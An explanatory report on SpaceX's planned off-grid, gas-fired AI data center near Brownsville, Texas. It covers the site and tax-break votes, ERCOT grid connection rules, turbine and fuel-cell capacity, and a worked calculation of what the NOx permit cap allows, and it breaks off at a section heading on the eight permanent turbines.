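# Environmental and energy concerns over SpaceX's gas-powered AI data center at Starbase, Texas

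## What SpaceX plans to build, and where

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company led by Elon Musk, plans to build a large artificial intelligence data center and a natural gas power plant to supply it near Brownsville, at the southern tip of Texas. The company expects to spend about $24 billion on the initial phases. The data center would be off-grid, meaning it would have no connection to the public electricity network, and equipment on the same tract of land would generate all its electricity. Most of the environmental argument follows from this arrangement, which would put the whole power supply and its exhaust beside a single city. An ordinary data center buys power from plants spread across a region.

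As of 6 December 2026, Texas regulators have approved a first set of gas turbines for the project but have not yet ruled on an application for a much larger set of fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Other parts of the project are still only planned. A local vote on a tax break is scheduled for 9 December.

The plan became public on Friday 6 November, when the city of Starbase, the small municipality that now contains the land, posted notice of a hearing on a tax break for SpaceX. The company wants to "construct, own, and operate a gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility", according to Hiar and Webb's *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX’s hometown* (2026). In the notice, the city put the initial investment at around $24 billion and left room for later expansion, according to Greenwood's *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by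 SpaceX executives* (2026). SpaceX confirmed the project on 12 November, when it announced investments of more than $24 billion in Texas and roughly $50 billion in a second campus in Cochise County, Arizona, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026). The owner and applicant is SpaceX itself, under its legal name, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., so it would be directly responsible for the plant's emissions, with no outside developer or utility involved.

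### The site and the city of Starbase

Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Announces Massive $74 Billion Investment To Build Two AI Supercomputing Campuses* describes a site of about 444 acres between Boca Chica Boulevard and the Port of Brownsville, close to Brownsville's landfill. SpaceX's permit papers call it the "Boca Chica Facility", a confusing name because Boca Chica beach and the rocket base beside it are a good distance away. The 956 Report, the local outlet that obtained those papers, placed the tract roughly 13 miles west of the launch pad for Starship, the company's largest rocket, in *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). Petroleum tank farms line the ship channel at the tract's port end, and the applicant's area map includes the Rio Grande and the Mexican border.

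The data center site is in Starbase's jurisdiction, but headlines that put it "at Starbase" are misleading about its location. Until this year the land was part of Brownsville. The city agreed in August to remove roughly 445 acres from its limits, and in return SpaceX would pay up to $220 million for water and wastewater projects, according to Garcia (2026), in *SpaceX to fund up to $220M in Brownsville water projects*. Ardary (2026), in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center*, reported that SpaceX had asked for the change. The change also means Brownsville's moratorium on data centers doesn't apply to the land, according to KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026).

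Starbase is a company town, a term its own government uses. SpaceX chose this stretch of coast for a private spaceport in August 2014. According to the city's published history, the company's engineers first lived on site in trailers and built rockets under large tents. Short test flights of Starship prototypes had begun by 2019, and the first attempts to reach orbit came in 2023. Families began moving in during 2022. SpaceX filed a request to incorporate the settlement in 2025, and voters elected the first city government that May. The city now has more than 500 full-time residents, most of them SpaceX employees and their families. SpaceX has also moved its headquarters there from Hawthorne, California, according to Cameron County's *2026 SPACEX ECONOMIC IMPACT RELEASE* (2025). Two of the three city commissioners who will consider the tax break work for SpaceX.

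Brownsville is very different from Starbase. About 24 percent of its residents live in poverty, more than double the national rate, and its median household earned $52,130 in 2024, compared with $78,000 nationally, according to *Brownsville lands $3.2B AI drone tech company* (Garcia, 2026). The two are separate communities with separate governments, so any account of who gains from the project and who breathes its exhaust has to distinguish between them.

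### Why a rocket company is building it

SpaceX entered the AI business in February 2026 by buying xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence firm, which had already built a large data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The two companies tied the merger to plans for data centers in space. Reuters reported that by the third quarter of the year, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the Texas project, brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

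The turbine papers that SpaceX filed in September do not mention a data center, so for two months the plant's purpose had to be inferred. SpaceX described its primary business at the site as "Power Generation" but, on the same form, gave the industry code for computer processing and data preparation. The 956 Report focused its story on that mismatch. The hearing notice confirmed in November that the plant was for a data center.

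In a second air permit application, for the fuel cells, SpaceX states that the facility would train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of satellites that would work as data centers in orbit. In late November, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, approved the launch of one million of them for the project, according to 金融界's *SpaceX拟为得州240亿美元数据中心部署约4.3吉瓦Bloom燃料电池* (2026). The Texas site would train the model, which takes long, power-hungry computation, and the satellites would later run it. The site would use the same custom chips that SpaceX is designing for orbit, according to Сизов's *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

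SpaceX may be planning two data centers on the land. TechCrunch also reported that turbines would power a separate AI data center with conventional chips, and SpaceX has told the state that the turbine and fuel cell projects are economically independent of each other, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘* (2026). That claim matters a great deal in the permit dispute. It is unclear whether the $24 billion covers both data centers. Walton (2026), in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*, treats the fuel cells as the power supply for the $24 billion data center, but the city posted its notice a week before SpaceX applied for the fuel cell permit.

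### Timeline

All dates are in 2026. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) is the state agency that issues air permits. A tax abatement is an agreement to waive part or all of a property tax for some years.

- February: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- August: Brownsville agrees to release the land from its city limits.
- 8 September: SpaceX's consultants file the turbine registration with TCEQ.
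- September: Governor Greg Abbott directs TCEQ to pause permits for data centers.
- 15 October: SpaceX asks Cameron County for a tax abatement.
- 6 November: Starbase posts its hearing notice. Press coverage of the plan begins on 9 November.
- 12 November: SpaceX announces the Texas and Arizona campuses.
- 13 November: SpaceX applies to TCEQ for the fuel cells. On the same day, groups opposed to the project file a complaint about early construction.
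- 16 November: TCEQ resumes data center permitting and approves the turbines.
- 17 November: Cameron County's commissioners vote against the tax abatement.
- 9 December, still to come: the Starbase City Commission holds its hearing and considers a ten-year, 100 percent property tax abatement.

According to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), TCEQ restarted its permitting on a Monday in mid-November without telling the public, and the turbine approval came the same day. Abbott leaves office in January. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, made halting data center construction central to her campaign, according to Giella's *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (2026).

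### Units and pollutants

Arguments about the plant depend on two quantities that are easy to confuse, power and energy. Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Energy is the total produced or used over time, measured in megawatt-hours. A 748-megawatt plant running at full output for one day generates about 18,000 megawatt-hours. A plant's emissions depend on how much energy it generates over a year, but the figures in headlines are nearly always for power.

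Running at full output all year, SpaceX's first turbines would produce enough electricity for roughly 560,000 average homes, and its fuel cells enough for about 3.2 million. These figures assume that one megawatt serves about 750 homes. That ratio comes from an estimate in California Insider that a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant, which Chevron plans for a Microsoft data center in West Texas, would meet the needs of more than 2 million homes.

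Three substances come up repeatedly in the chapters on emissions and air quality. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature. They irritate the lungs and help create ozone and fine particles. PM2.5 means airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Carbon dioxide does little direct harm to people living near a plant, but it is the main gas causing global warming, and anything that runs on natural gas releases it.

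### How large the plant would be

News reports have given the project at least four different sizes. Three of them come from SpaceX's own filings and describe different equipment.

| Capacity | Equipment | Document | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 748 MW | 35 temporary gas turbines | Turbine registration, 8 September | Permitted on 16 November |
| 708 MW | Eight larger turbines to replace them | Same registration | Planned, with no date |
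| 4.3 GW | More than 13,000 fuel cells | Fuel cell application, 13 November | Under review |

The two turbine figures should not be added together, because the permanent turbines would replace the initial ones. SpaceX wrote in the registration that the permanent turbines would start up "as the initial units are removed from the site", so the plant's capacity would stay roughly the same during the change. The company gave no schedule for the replacement and listed the start of both construction and operation as "TBD". TechCrunch reported instead that eight of the original 35 turbines would stay. 凤凰网科技 compared the two accounts and concluded that they refer to different machines. The registration is the better source here because it lists the eight replacements as a much larger model that is not in the first set.

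The fuel cells would have a capacity of 4.3 gigawatts, about six times that of the permanent turbines and more than that of four conventional nuclear reactors. If SpaceX built both, the site would have around 5 gigawatts of generating equipment. It is hard to tell from the filings whether the site needs both. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) reports that the application does not establish that the fuel cells would supply all of the site's electricity. Bloom Energy, the manufacturer, expects to be making 4 to 5 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2027, about double its present rate, so SpaceX's order would take up roughly a year of that expanded output.

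The fourth figure, 10 gigawatts, does not apply to this site. It appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*, which calls the project a "massive 10 gigawatt site". The figure probably comes from Musk, who told investors in October that SpaceX planned to build at least 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity across the whole company in 2027, according to Hiar and Webb. 10/12 Industry Report's *SpaceX turns increasingly to natural gas to provide AI power needs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal estimate that fits this explanation, in which the company's total data center power grows from roughly 2 gigawatts to about 10, or possibly 15, by the end of 2027.

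SpaceX's two data centers around Memphis had about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity between them in July, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (2026), so the fuel cells planned for Texas would alone be more than four times as large. The Arizona campus could reach 6 gigawatts at full buildout, more than everything proposed for Texas. But Texas is the only place where SpaceX proposes to do without the grid. In Arizona it intends to work with local electric cooperatives, and Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*, describes that project as a 6-gigawatt draw on the grid.

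## Why the data center would make its own power instead of using the grid

SpaceX is most likely avoiding the grid to save time. A new customer of this size would probably have to wait until summer 2027 just to enter the next round of connection studies. If it then needed new transmission lines, those could take another five to seven years. SpaceX has built computing clusters in three or four months.

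SpaceX is taking the same approach elsewhere in Texas, where it and Tesla plan a chip factory in Grimes County. "We're bringing our own power," Riley Trettel, who oversees energy and data center development for SpaceX, told a public meeting about the factory, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants* (2026). Trettel said the factory would have gas plants and very large batteries.

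### How a large customer joins the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission regulates it. ERCOT counts any single site that draws more than 75 MW as a large user. In a June explainer, ERCOT (2026) described how such a site now gets connected. Put together with the state's other rules, the process runs roughly like this:

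1. The developer sends a request through the local utility that owns the wires, pays for a first study and shows that it controls the land.
2. ERCOT studies what the new demand would do to the grid.
3. ERCOT decides how much power the grid can deliver to the project and which lines need upgrading. The developer puts up financial security, and the utilities build the upgrades.
4. ERCOT gives a final approval to energize, and the site starts drawing power.

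Until this year, ERCOT studied large projects' requests for power one at a time. That stopped working because each project changed the conditions for the others, so a new request could invalidate a finished study for a project far ahead of it, and ERCOT had to redo the study. In June, regulators approved a new system in which ERCOT studies projects in groups, starting with Batch Zero. Some projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. Others may get all the power they asked for, part of it, or a place in a later batch. Batch Zero divides up power for 2028 to 2032, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a state Senate committee. A project that depends on the study is therefore unlikely to get power before 2028.

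That timetable has since slipped. ERCOT meant to tell developers their allocations in spring 2027 and publish the final transmission plan that fall. But on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the process before any more could move forward. This order is separate from the September pause on air permits. The audit covers, among other things, whether each project will rely on ERCOT or supply its own power, according to Lahoti and Suazo (2026) in *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*. ERCOT still sent out conditional classifications on 3 September, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). It aims to file the audit by 10 December, but has said it will miss the April 2027 deadline for the study and has not set a new one, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

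SpaceX probably couldn't have joined Batch Zero anyway. The deadline for the required studies was 10 July, a month before Brownsville agreed to release the land and two months before SpaceX filed its turbine papers. Unless someone had already completed a study for this tract, a request would have to go into the next batch, which opens to applications in summer 2027. New transmission in Texas takes five to seven years, according to *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026), an essay on Texas air permits and data centers. A connection that needed major new lines might not be ready until well into the 2030s. Some sites don't need major new lines, and ERCOT now offers earlier access to customers who let it cut their power when local lines are overloaded, but even that is slow for a company that wants to train a model next year.

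### How much of the queue is real

News reports often illustrate the wait with an ERCOT figure, 474 GW, the total demand of large customers asking to connect. Vegas gave it to the senators on 29 July as the total for June and said data centers made up about 90 percent of it. Abbott then used it in the letter ordering the audit. It is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, a preliminary 91,134 MW on 22 July (ERCOT, 2026). The queue was 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It was probably still growing after June, since a breakdown dated 28 July in the Vegas presentation adds up to nearly 500 GW.

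Nobody expects Texas to build all of this. In its report for April, when the queue was 445.8 GW, ERCOT (2026) gave the amount at each stage:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Nearly three quarters of the queue consisted of projects that had not given ERCOT enough information to begin a review. A place in line costs little compared with a data center, and a site with power is worth a great deal, so developers have reason to request power before they have a tenant or financing. They also have reason to submit requests in several places for one project and build wherever they get approval first. ERCOT counts each of those requests in its total.

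Approved projects don't use all their approved power right away either. By July ERCOT had approved 9,456 MW of large users, whose individual peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW. Part of that gap exists because data centers are built and filled over several years. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the governor's audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand. That is about a tenth of the headline figure and perhaps a better guide to future demand, though it is still more than half of the current record peak.

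The 474 GW figure is therefore a poor measure of how long SpaceX would wait, since speculative projects drop out when they have to pay. Until then, they slow down everyone else because ERCOT has to find out which projects are speculative.

### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas passed a law in June 2025, Senate Bill 6, largely to sort real projects from speculative ones and to protect other customers from paying for lines that a data center never uses. The Texas Legislature told the Public Utility Commission to write connection standards for sites above 75 MW, and allowed it to choose a lower threshold. Under the law a large customer must:

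- disclose any similar connection requests it has made elsewhere in Texas;
- pay at least $100,000 for the first study;
- show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site;
- disclose whether it has backup generators that could carry at least half its demand.

Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* describes these duties. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used up the reserves it can buy on the market, it can order a site with backup generators to run them or cut its demand. Large customers must also contribute to the cost of connecting to the grid, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities that have not opened their areas to competition must likewise pass reasonable connection costs on to the large customer.

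Hester argues that Senate Bill 6 had the perverse effect of encouraging developers to stay off the grid altogether, because it raised the cost of joining. Developers were already putting generators on site to avoid the queue for a connection. A fully separate plant also avoids the studies, the connection costs and ERCOT's authority to cut its supply.

Time seems to explain SpaceX's choice better than the cost of connecting to the grid. The fees don't look large enough to explain it. At $50,000 per megawatt, the security required for Batch Zero would come to about $37 million for a 748 MW site and $215 million for 4.3 GW, less than 1 percent of a $24 billion project. A newer rule could cost far more. It requires large users to "ride through" brief voltage disturbances, or stay connected, because their sudden departure could destabilize the grid. An industry representative put the cost at $500,000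 to $1 million per megawatt, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. For 4.3 GW that would be roughly $2 billion to $4 billion, but the estimate comes from a group that wanted a weaker rule, and an off-grid site also has to protect its computers from its own disturbances.

### SpaceX's schedule

In the filing for its share offering, SpaceX says it built its first computing cluster in Memphis in 122 days and the one at its second site there in 91. Outside observers have since found a similar pace. SpaceX finished one recent building in Memphis in about five months and should need about four for another just across the state line in Mississippi, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

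SpaceX has raised its company-wide goal for 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW. In early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction and had identified sites for more than 9 GW, including Starbase. They consider the goal possible, but no company has built so much so quickly. They wrote that SpaceX builds so fast that it often finds a site's power supply partway through construction. By their count, it controls a little over 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of data centers.

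Going off-grid avoids the wait for a grid connection, but makers of the largest gas turbines are quoting delivery dates in the 2030s, according to Hester. This shortage may be why SpaceX plans to start with smaller temporary turbines and has turned to fuel cells for most of the capacity.

### How a plant works without a grid

On any electrical network, generators have to produce power at the moment someone uses it. When demand exceeds supply, the turbines slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its standard 60 cycles a second. Excess supply raises the frequency. If it strays too far from the standard, protective equipment disconnects machines to prevent damage, and the disconnections can turn a small imbalance into a blackout. A big grid has hundreds of heavy spinning generators whose momentum cushions sudden changes, while an off-grid plant has only its own generators.

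AI training is difficult for an on-site gas plant to power. Tens of thousands of chips calculate in step, then pause together to exchange results. Their power use drops with each pause, so a large part of the site's demand can disappear and return within seconds. A gas turbine can't change its output that quickly without straining the machine or disturbing the frequency of the electricity it supplies.

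Batteries can respond in a fraction of a second, charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume, which keeps the load on the turbines nearly steady. If a turbine fails, the batteries can also supply its share of the power for the minutes it takes to start a spare.

SpaceX already relies on batteries when it builds data centers this way. At Colossus 2, its second data center in the Memphis area, it is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of them, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think could soon be the largest battery installation in the world. Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries for power networks, are reportedly at the Starbase site too. No count of them is available, so Colossus 2 is the best available comparison. Batteries with that capacity could supply 748 MW for just under eight hours, but 4.3 GW for only about 80 minutes.

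Batteries don't generate electricity, so at a site with no grid connection and no solar panels, all the electricity they deliver comes from gas the plant burned earlier, and some energy is lost in charging and discharging. They can still save fuel. Without batteries, a plant has to keep spare turbines running at low output, where they are inefficient, so that they are ready to take over if something breaks. Batteries can supply power while a spare starts, so the spares can stay off until they are needed.

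The plant still needs those spares, and more of them than a grid would. The eight permanent turbines would average about 88 MW each, so one breakdown would remove an eighth of the plant's capacity. If SpaceX planned for one turbine failing while another was down for maintenance, the 708 MW plant could reliably serve only about 530 MW of demand. On the ERCOT grid, losing an 88 MW turbine would remove power equal to about 0.1 percent of the July peak, and other plants would cover it. The 35 temporary units, at about 21 MW each, are easier to back up because each failure removes less capacity.

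### What it means for other electricity customers

The best argument for SpaceX's approach is that it leaves scarce grid power for everyone else. At full output, the fuel cells alone would produce almost 5 percent of ERCOT's record demand. Texas added about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media, far less than data center developers are requesting. Hester cites a University of Houston projection that the state could be short by about 27 GW, and possibly 40, by 2035 unless it invests heavily in new plants and lines. A data center with its own generators doesn't add to that shortage. If the AI business shrinks, other customers also won't have to pay for an idle transmission line built to serve it.

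How much going off-grid saves other customers depends on who would have paid for the grid connection. In June Abbott asked regulators to make data center developers fund the electric infrastructure they need, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). A proposal before the commission this summer would also stop utilities from recovering the cost of new large connections through general transmission rates, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. If Texas makes data centers pay their full share, going off-grid saves other customers much less. A large grid user that paid its full share could even lower other customers' bills a little by helping to cover the fixed cost of existing lines.

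Off-grid supply also has drawbacks for grid customers. ERCOT can't draw power from a disconnected plant in an emergency, however much spare capacity the plant has. And SpaceX would still compete with the grid's power plants for turbines and gas.

The project would still have caused pollution if it had used the grid. ERCOT's electricity comes from wind, solar and nuclear plants as well as gas and coal, so the average megawatt-hour from the grid causes less pollution than one made entirely from gas. But wind and solar farms already sell nearly everything they can produce, so when a huge new customer arrives, most of the extra power comes from gas plants. Hester cites modelling in which data centers and cryptocurrency raise carbon dioxide emissions from the whole US power sector by 13 to 28 percent by 2030.

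Using the grid would probably have made the data center's power cleaner. Many of the gas plants on the grid use their exhaust heat to make more electricity, while SpaceX's simple-cycle turbines would waste that heat and burn more fuel for the same output. Grid operators normally run such turbines only for the few hours when demand is highest, but at Starbase they would run day and night. The grid is also likely to get cleaner over the life of the data center, which an off-grid gas plant would not benefit from. Solar and batteries make up about 71 percent of the generating capacity that developers are now asking to connect to ERCOT, and gas less than 18 percent. The fuel cells would waste less energy than the turbines, but they would also run on gas.

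SpaceX could also have combined on-site power with a grid connection. ERCOT lets customers who build their own generation request a smaller connection, with the on-site plant counting toward their needs. A site could start on its own power, add a grid connection later, and then use its turbines mainly as backup. This would spare other customers most of the burden and let the turbines run far less, but it would also subject the site to the studies and ERCOT emergency powers that an off-grid site avoids.

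### Whether solar power would fit

It is unclear whether SpaceX considered solar power for the site. Its two applications to the state cover only gas-powered equipment, but they are for air permits, which solar panels don't need.

The site is too small to run the data center on solar power. As a rule of thumb, a large solar farm needs about six acres per megawatt and averages about a quarter of its full output over a year. Panels covering all 444 acres would therefore average less than 20 MW. To average 700 MW, roughly the capacity of the turbines, SpaceX would need about 2,800 MW of panels on about 17,000 acres. That is 38 times the size of the site and more than the roughly 13,000 acres SpaceX controls around the Grimes County factory. It would also need nearly 10 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night, well above what it is installing at Colossus 2, and it would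 still need gas during a run of cloudy days. Matching the fuel cells' 4.3 GW would take about six times as much land, panels, and batteries.

A smaller solar farm would be more realistic. With 500 MW of panels on about 3,000 acres nearby, SpaceX could cut the gas use of a steady 700 MW load by around 18 percent. It would need no overnight storage, because the data center would use all the solar power as the panels produced it. Finding the land and running a private line to it would take time, but the data center could start on turbines and add the panels later.

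Other off-grid developers in Texas already plan to combine gas with solar and batteries. Pacifico Energy plans to install all three on a single ranch in Pecos County, including 7.65 GW of gas generation. Project Matador, near Amarillo, would also include nuclear power in a private grid of nearly 17 GW. Both projects would still depend heavily on gas, and both have far more room than SpaceX has between Boca Chica Boulevard and the port.

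## The gas turbines and what they would emit

SpaceX's first 35 gas turbines could release roughly 3.8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year at full output, a figure calculated from the size of the plant. Their permit limits nitrogen oxides (NOx) to 248.86 tons a year, which SpaceX proposed and the state accepted. That limit is tight for a plant this big. To run every turbine at full output all year, SpaceX would have to keep NOx to about two parts per million of the exhaust, which requires chemical treatment as well as clean burners. With weaker controls, it would have to run the turbines less. All tons are US short tons of 2,000 pounds.

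### From air intake to exhaust

A gas turbine is much like a jet engine that turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. In the simple-cycle type, the process runs like this:

1. A compressor pulls in air through filters and squeezes it to somewhere between 13 and 25 times normal pressure, depending on the model.
2. In the combustor, nozzles feed natural gas into the compressed air, and the mixture burns in a continuous flame.
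3. The hot gas expands through a series of bladed wheels and spins them.
4. The spinning shaft drives the compressor and the generator. The compressor takes half or more of the power.
5. The exhaust, still at around 500°C, passes through any treatment equipment and leaves by a stack.

A combined-cycle plant uses that leftover heat to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. The usual measure of a plant's efficiency is its heat rate, the fuel energy it needs for each megawatt-hour of electricity. A simple-cycle plant needs roughly 10 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour, which means about 34 percent of the energy in the gas becomes electricity. A modern combined-cycle plant needs less than 7 million. But it also needs boilers, a steam turbine and a cooling system, which take much longer to build than it takes to park and connect a trailer-mounted turbine.

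### Where the pollutants come from

Natural gas contains almost no nitrogen, so nearly all the nitrogen in NOx comes from the air. Above roughly 1,500°C, nitrogen and oxygen in the air begin to react to form nitric oxide, some of which later turns into nitrogen dioxide. The reaction speeds up steeply as the temperature rises, so a few hot spots in a flame can produce most of a turbine's NOx.

Unlike NOx, carbon monoxide forms when part of the flame is too cool, or the gas leaves the combustor too soon, for all the carbon to become carbon dioxide. Formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, is another product of incomplete burning. Emissions of both increase when a turbine is starting up or running at low output. Engineers therefore can't solve the NOx problem just by cooling the flame, because beyond a certain point that would produce more carbon monoxide and formaldehyde.

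A gas turbine's exhaust contains particles, even though it is usually invisible and gas leaves very little ash. The particles come from unburned fuel, lubricating oil, traces of sulfur and dust that gets past the air filters, and nearly all are small enough to count as PM2.5. When Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, gave notice of a lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, it named fine particles and formaldehyde as well as NOx.

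### How operators cut NOx

A conventional burner sprays fuel into the flame, where some pockets get the ideal mix of fuel and air and burn very hot. A low-NOx burner mixes the gas with plenty of extra air before lighting it, which makes the flame cooler and more even. Some turbines get a similar effect by injecting water. Low-NOx burners work best near full output. When an operator turns the turbine down, the thin mixture could stop burning, so the controls switch to a richer mixture and NOx goes up. The batteries at the site should help by keeping the load on the turbines steady.

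The developer of a gas export terminal in Port Arthur, Texas, proposed limiting its turbines to 9 parts per million (ppm) of NOx and 25 ppm of carbon monoxide, according to the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that ruled on the project's permit. Those levels are typical of good burners with no further treatment.

Cutting NOx much further usually takes selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Equipment downstream of the turbine sprays ammonia into the exhaust, which then flows through a honeycomb coated with a catalyst. There, the ammonia reacts with NOx to form nitrogen and water. SCR commonly removes 80 to 90 percent or more of the NOx, so it could bring exhaust at 9 ppm down to 2 ppm or less.

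The SCR catalyst works only within a certain temperature range, so it does little for the first minutes after a cold start. Simple-cycle exhaust is often so hot that operators have to cool it with extra air or buy a more heat-resistant catalyst. Some of the ammonia also goes up the stack unreacted, which engineers call ammonia slip. Injecting more ammonia to remove the last of the NOx increases this slip.

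SpaceX probably intends to use SCR in Texas. The process diagram in its registration, which The 956 Report published, shows exhaust treatment after the turbines. In a statement about the Southaven site, xAI said it was investing to equip all of the company's mobile turbines with advanced controls, including SCR. It gave no date, so the statement doesn't establish that each turbine near Brownsville will have a working SCR unit on the day it starts. The NOx cap is better evidence that SpaceX intends to use SCR, because under the cap the plant would be of little use to the company without it.

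### The 35 turbines and their replacements

SpaceX listed five models in the registration it filed in September:

| Model | Number | MW each | Total MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova TM2500 (Plus) Gen 6, temporary | 6 | 25.4 | 152.4 |
| GE Vernova TM2500 (+G4) Gen 8, temporary | 2 | 27.4 | 54.8 |
| Mitsubishi FT8, temporary | 9 | 27.1 | 243.9 |
| Solar SMT-130, temporary | 18 | 16.48 | 296.6 |
| **All temporary units** | **35** | | **747.7** |
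| GE Vernova 7E, permanent | 8 | 88.56 | 708.5 |

The temporary turbines are mobile and can arrive by truck. The GE Vernova and Mitsubishi models are descended from aircraft engines, which are light for the power they produce. The buyer seems to have taken whatever was available in a shortage, since the mix includes four models from three manufacturers. That mix also makes the plant's emissions harder to predict, because each model has its own burners and efficiency. The 7E is much heavier and designed to stay in one place.

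The November permit covers the 35 temporary turbines and then the eight permanent ones, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Thomas writes for Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and their power plants. Cleanview's analysis of satellite images found that SpaceX had started installing the temporary turbines before it had the permit, but the images don't establish that any of them was generating power. The eight permanent turbines are still only planned.

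### What the NOx cap allows

The cap is 1.14 tons below the 250-ton threshold at which a plant like this faces a stricter federal review. SpaceX proposed it in the registration for the 35 temporary turbines, and the state kept the same value in the permit, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Whether 248.86 tons is a little or a lot depends on how much electricity the plant makes, which takes a short calculation:

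- Running at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, 748 MW of turbines would generate about 6.55 million megawatt-hours.
- The cap of 248.86 tons is 497,720 pounds. Spread over that much electricity, it allows about 0.076 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour.
- At a heat rate of 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, that is 0.0076 pounds per million Btu of gas.
- In turbine exhaust, measured in the standard way, 1 ppm of NOx corresponds to about 0.0037 pounds per million Btu. The cap therefore works out at about 2 ppm.

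The heat rate is an assumption, and SpaceX's turbines may well be less efficient. A heat rate of 11 million Btu would give 1.9 ppm, which barely changes the conclusion.

If pollution in the exhaust exceeds 2 ppm, the plant has to generate less electricity. The same calculation gives the following results for the 35 temporary turbines. Of these figures, only the plant's size and the cap come from SpaceX.

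| NOx in exhaust | NOx at full output all year | Share of full output the cap allows | Average power over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ppm | 241 tons | 100% | 748 MW |
| 3.8 ppm | 458 tons | 54% | 406 MW |
| 5 ppm | 603 tons | 41% | 308 MW |
| 9 ppm | 1,086 tons | 23% | 171 MW |

The 458-ton figure matches an estimate by another news outlet, which 凤凰网科技 cites as evidence that the cap limits how long the turbines can run as well as how many SpaceX can install. It works out to almost exactly 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, a round number that probably comes from the emission limit in the state's standard permit, whose conditions are written in advance, rather than from tests of these turbines. In that case, 458 tons is what the plant would emit if every turbine ran nonstop and only just met the limit. To stay under the annual cap, SpaceX would have to either cut emissions per megawatt-hour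 to little more than half the limit or leave almost half the plant's output unused.

The bottom row is the reason to expect SCR. With burners alone, at 9 ppm, SpaceX could average only 171 MW from a 748 MW plant, and it is unlikely to have bought 35 turbines during a shortage for the output of seven or eight. A more realistic plan would keep about a fifth of the capacity in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance and average around 600 MW. The exhaust would then have to average about 2.6 ppm, which is difficult for a mixed fleet of mobile turbines but achievable with good SCR equipment.

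SpaceX would have little room for error, since 1.14 tons of NOx is about 40 hours of full output at the average rate the cap allows. Startups and catalyst failures would use up the allowance quickly, because an hour at 9 ppm produces as much NOx as four and a half hours at 2 ppm. If emissions ran high in the spring, SpaceX might have to cut generation in the autumn, and the data center would have no other source of power. SpaceX would therefore have a strong incentive to keep the SCR working, and regulators would have good reason to check its emission records closely.

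An annual cap is less useful for limiting pollution on any given day. At 5 ppm and full output, the turbines would release about 1.7 tons of NOx a day, more than twice the daily average under the cap, and could do so for about five months before reaching the annual limit. This matters more for temporary equipment than for a permanent plant, because the cap might hardly limit the 35 turbines' emissions if they run for only part of a year.

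SpaceX's NOx cap appears ordinary for a plant of its size, at about 333 tons a year per gigawatt of capacity. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas plants that developers plan to build for US data centers, with a combined 143 GW of capacity and 44,281 tons of NOx a year, or about 310 tons per gigawatt. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of plants.

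### The figure for eight turbines

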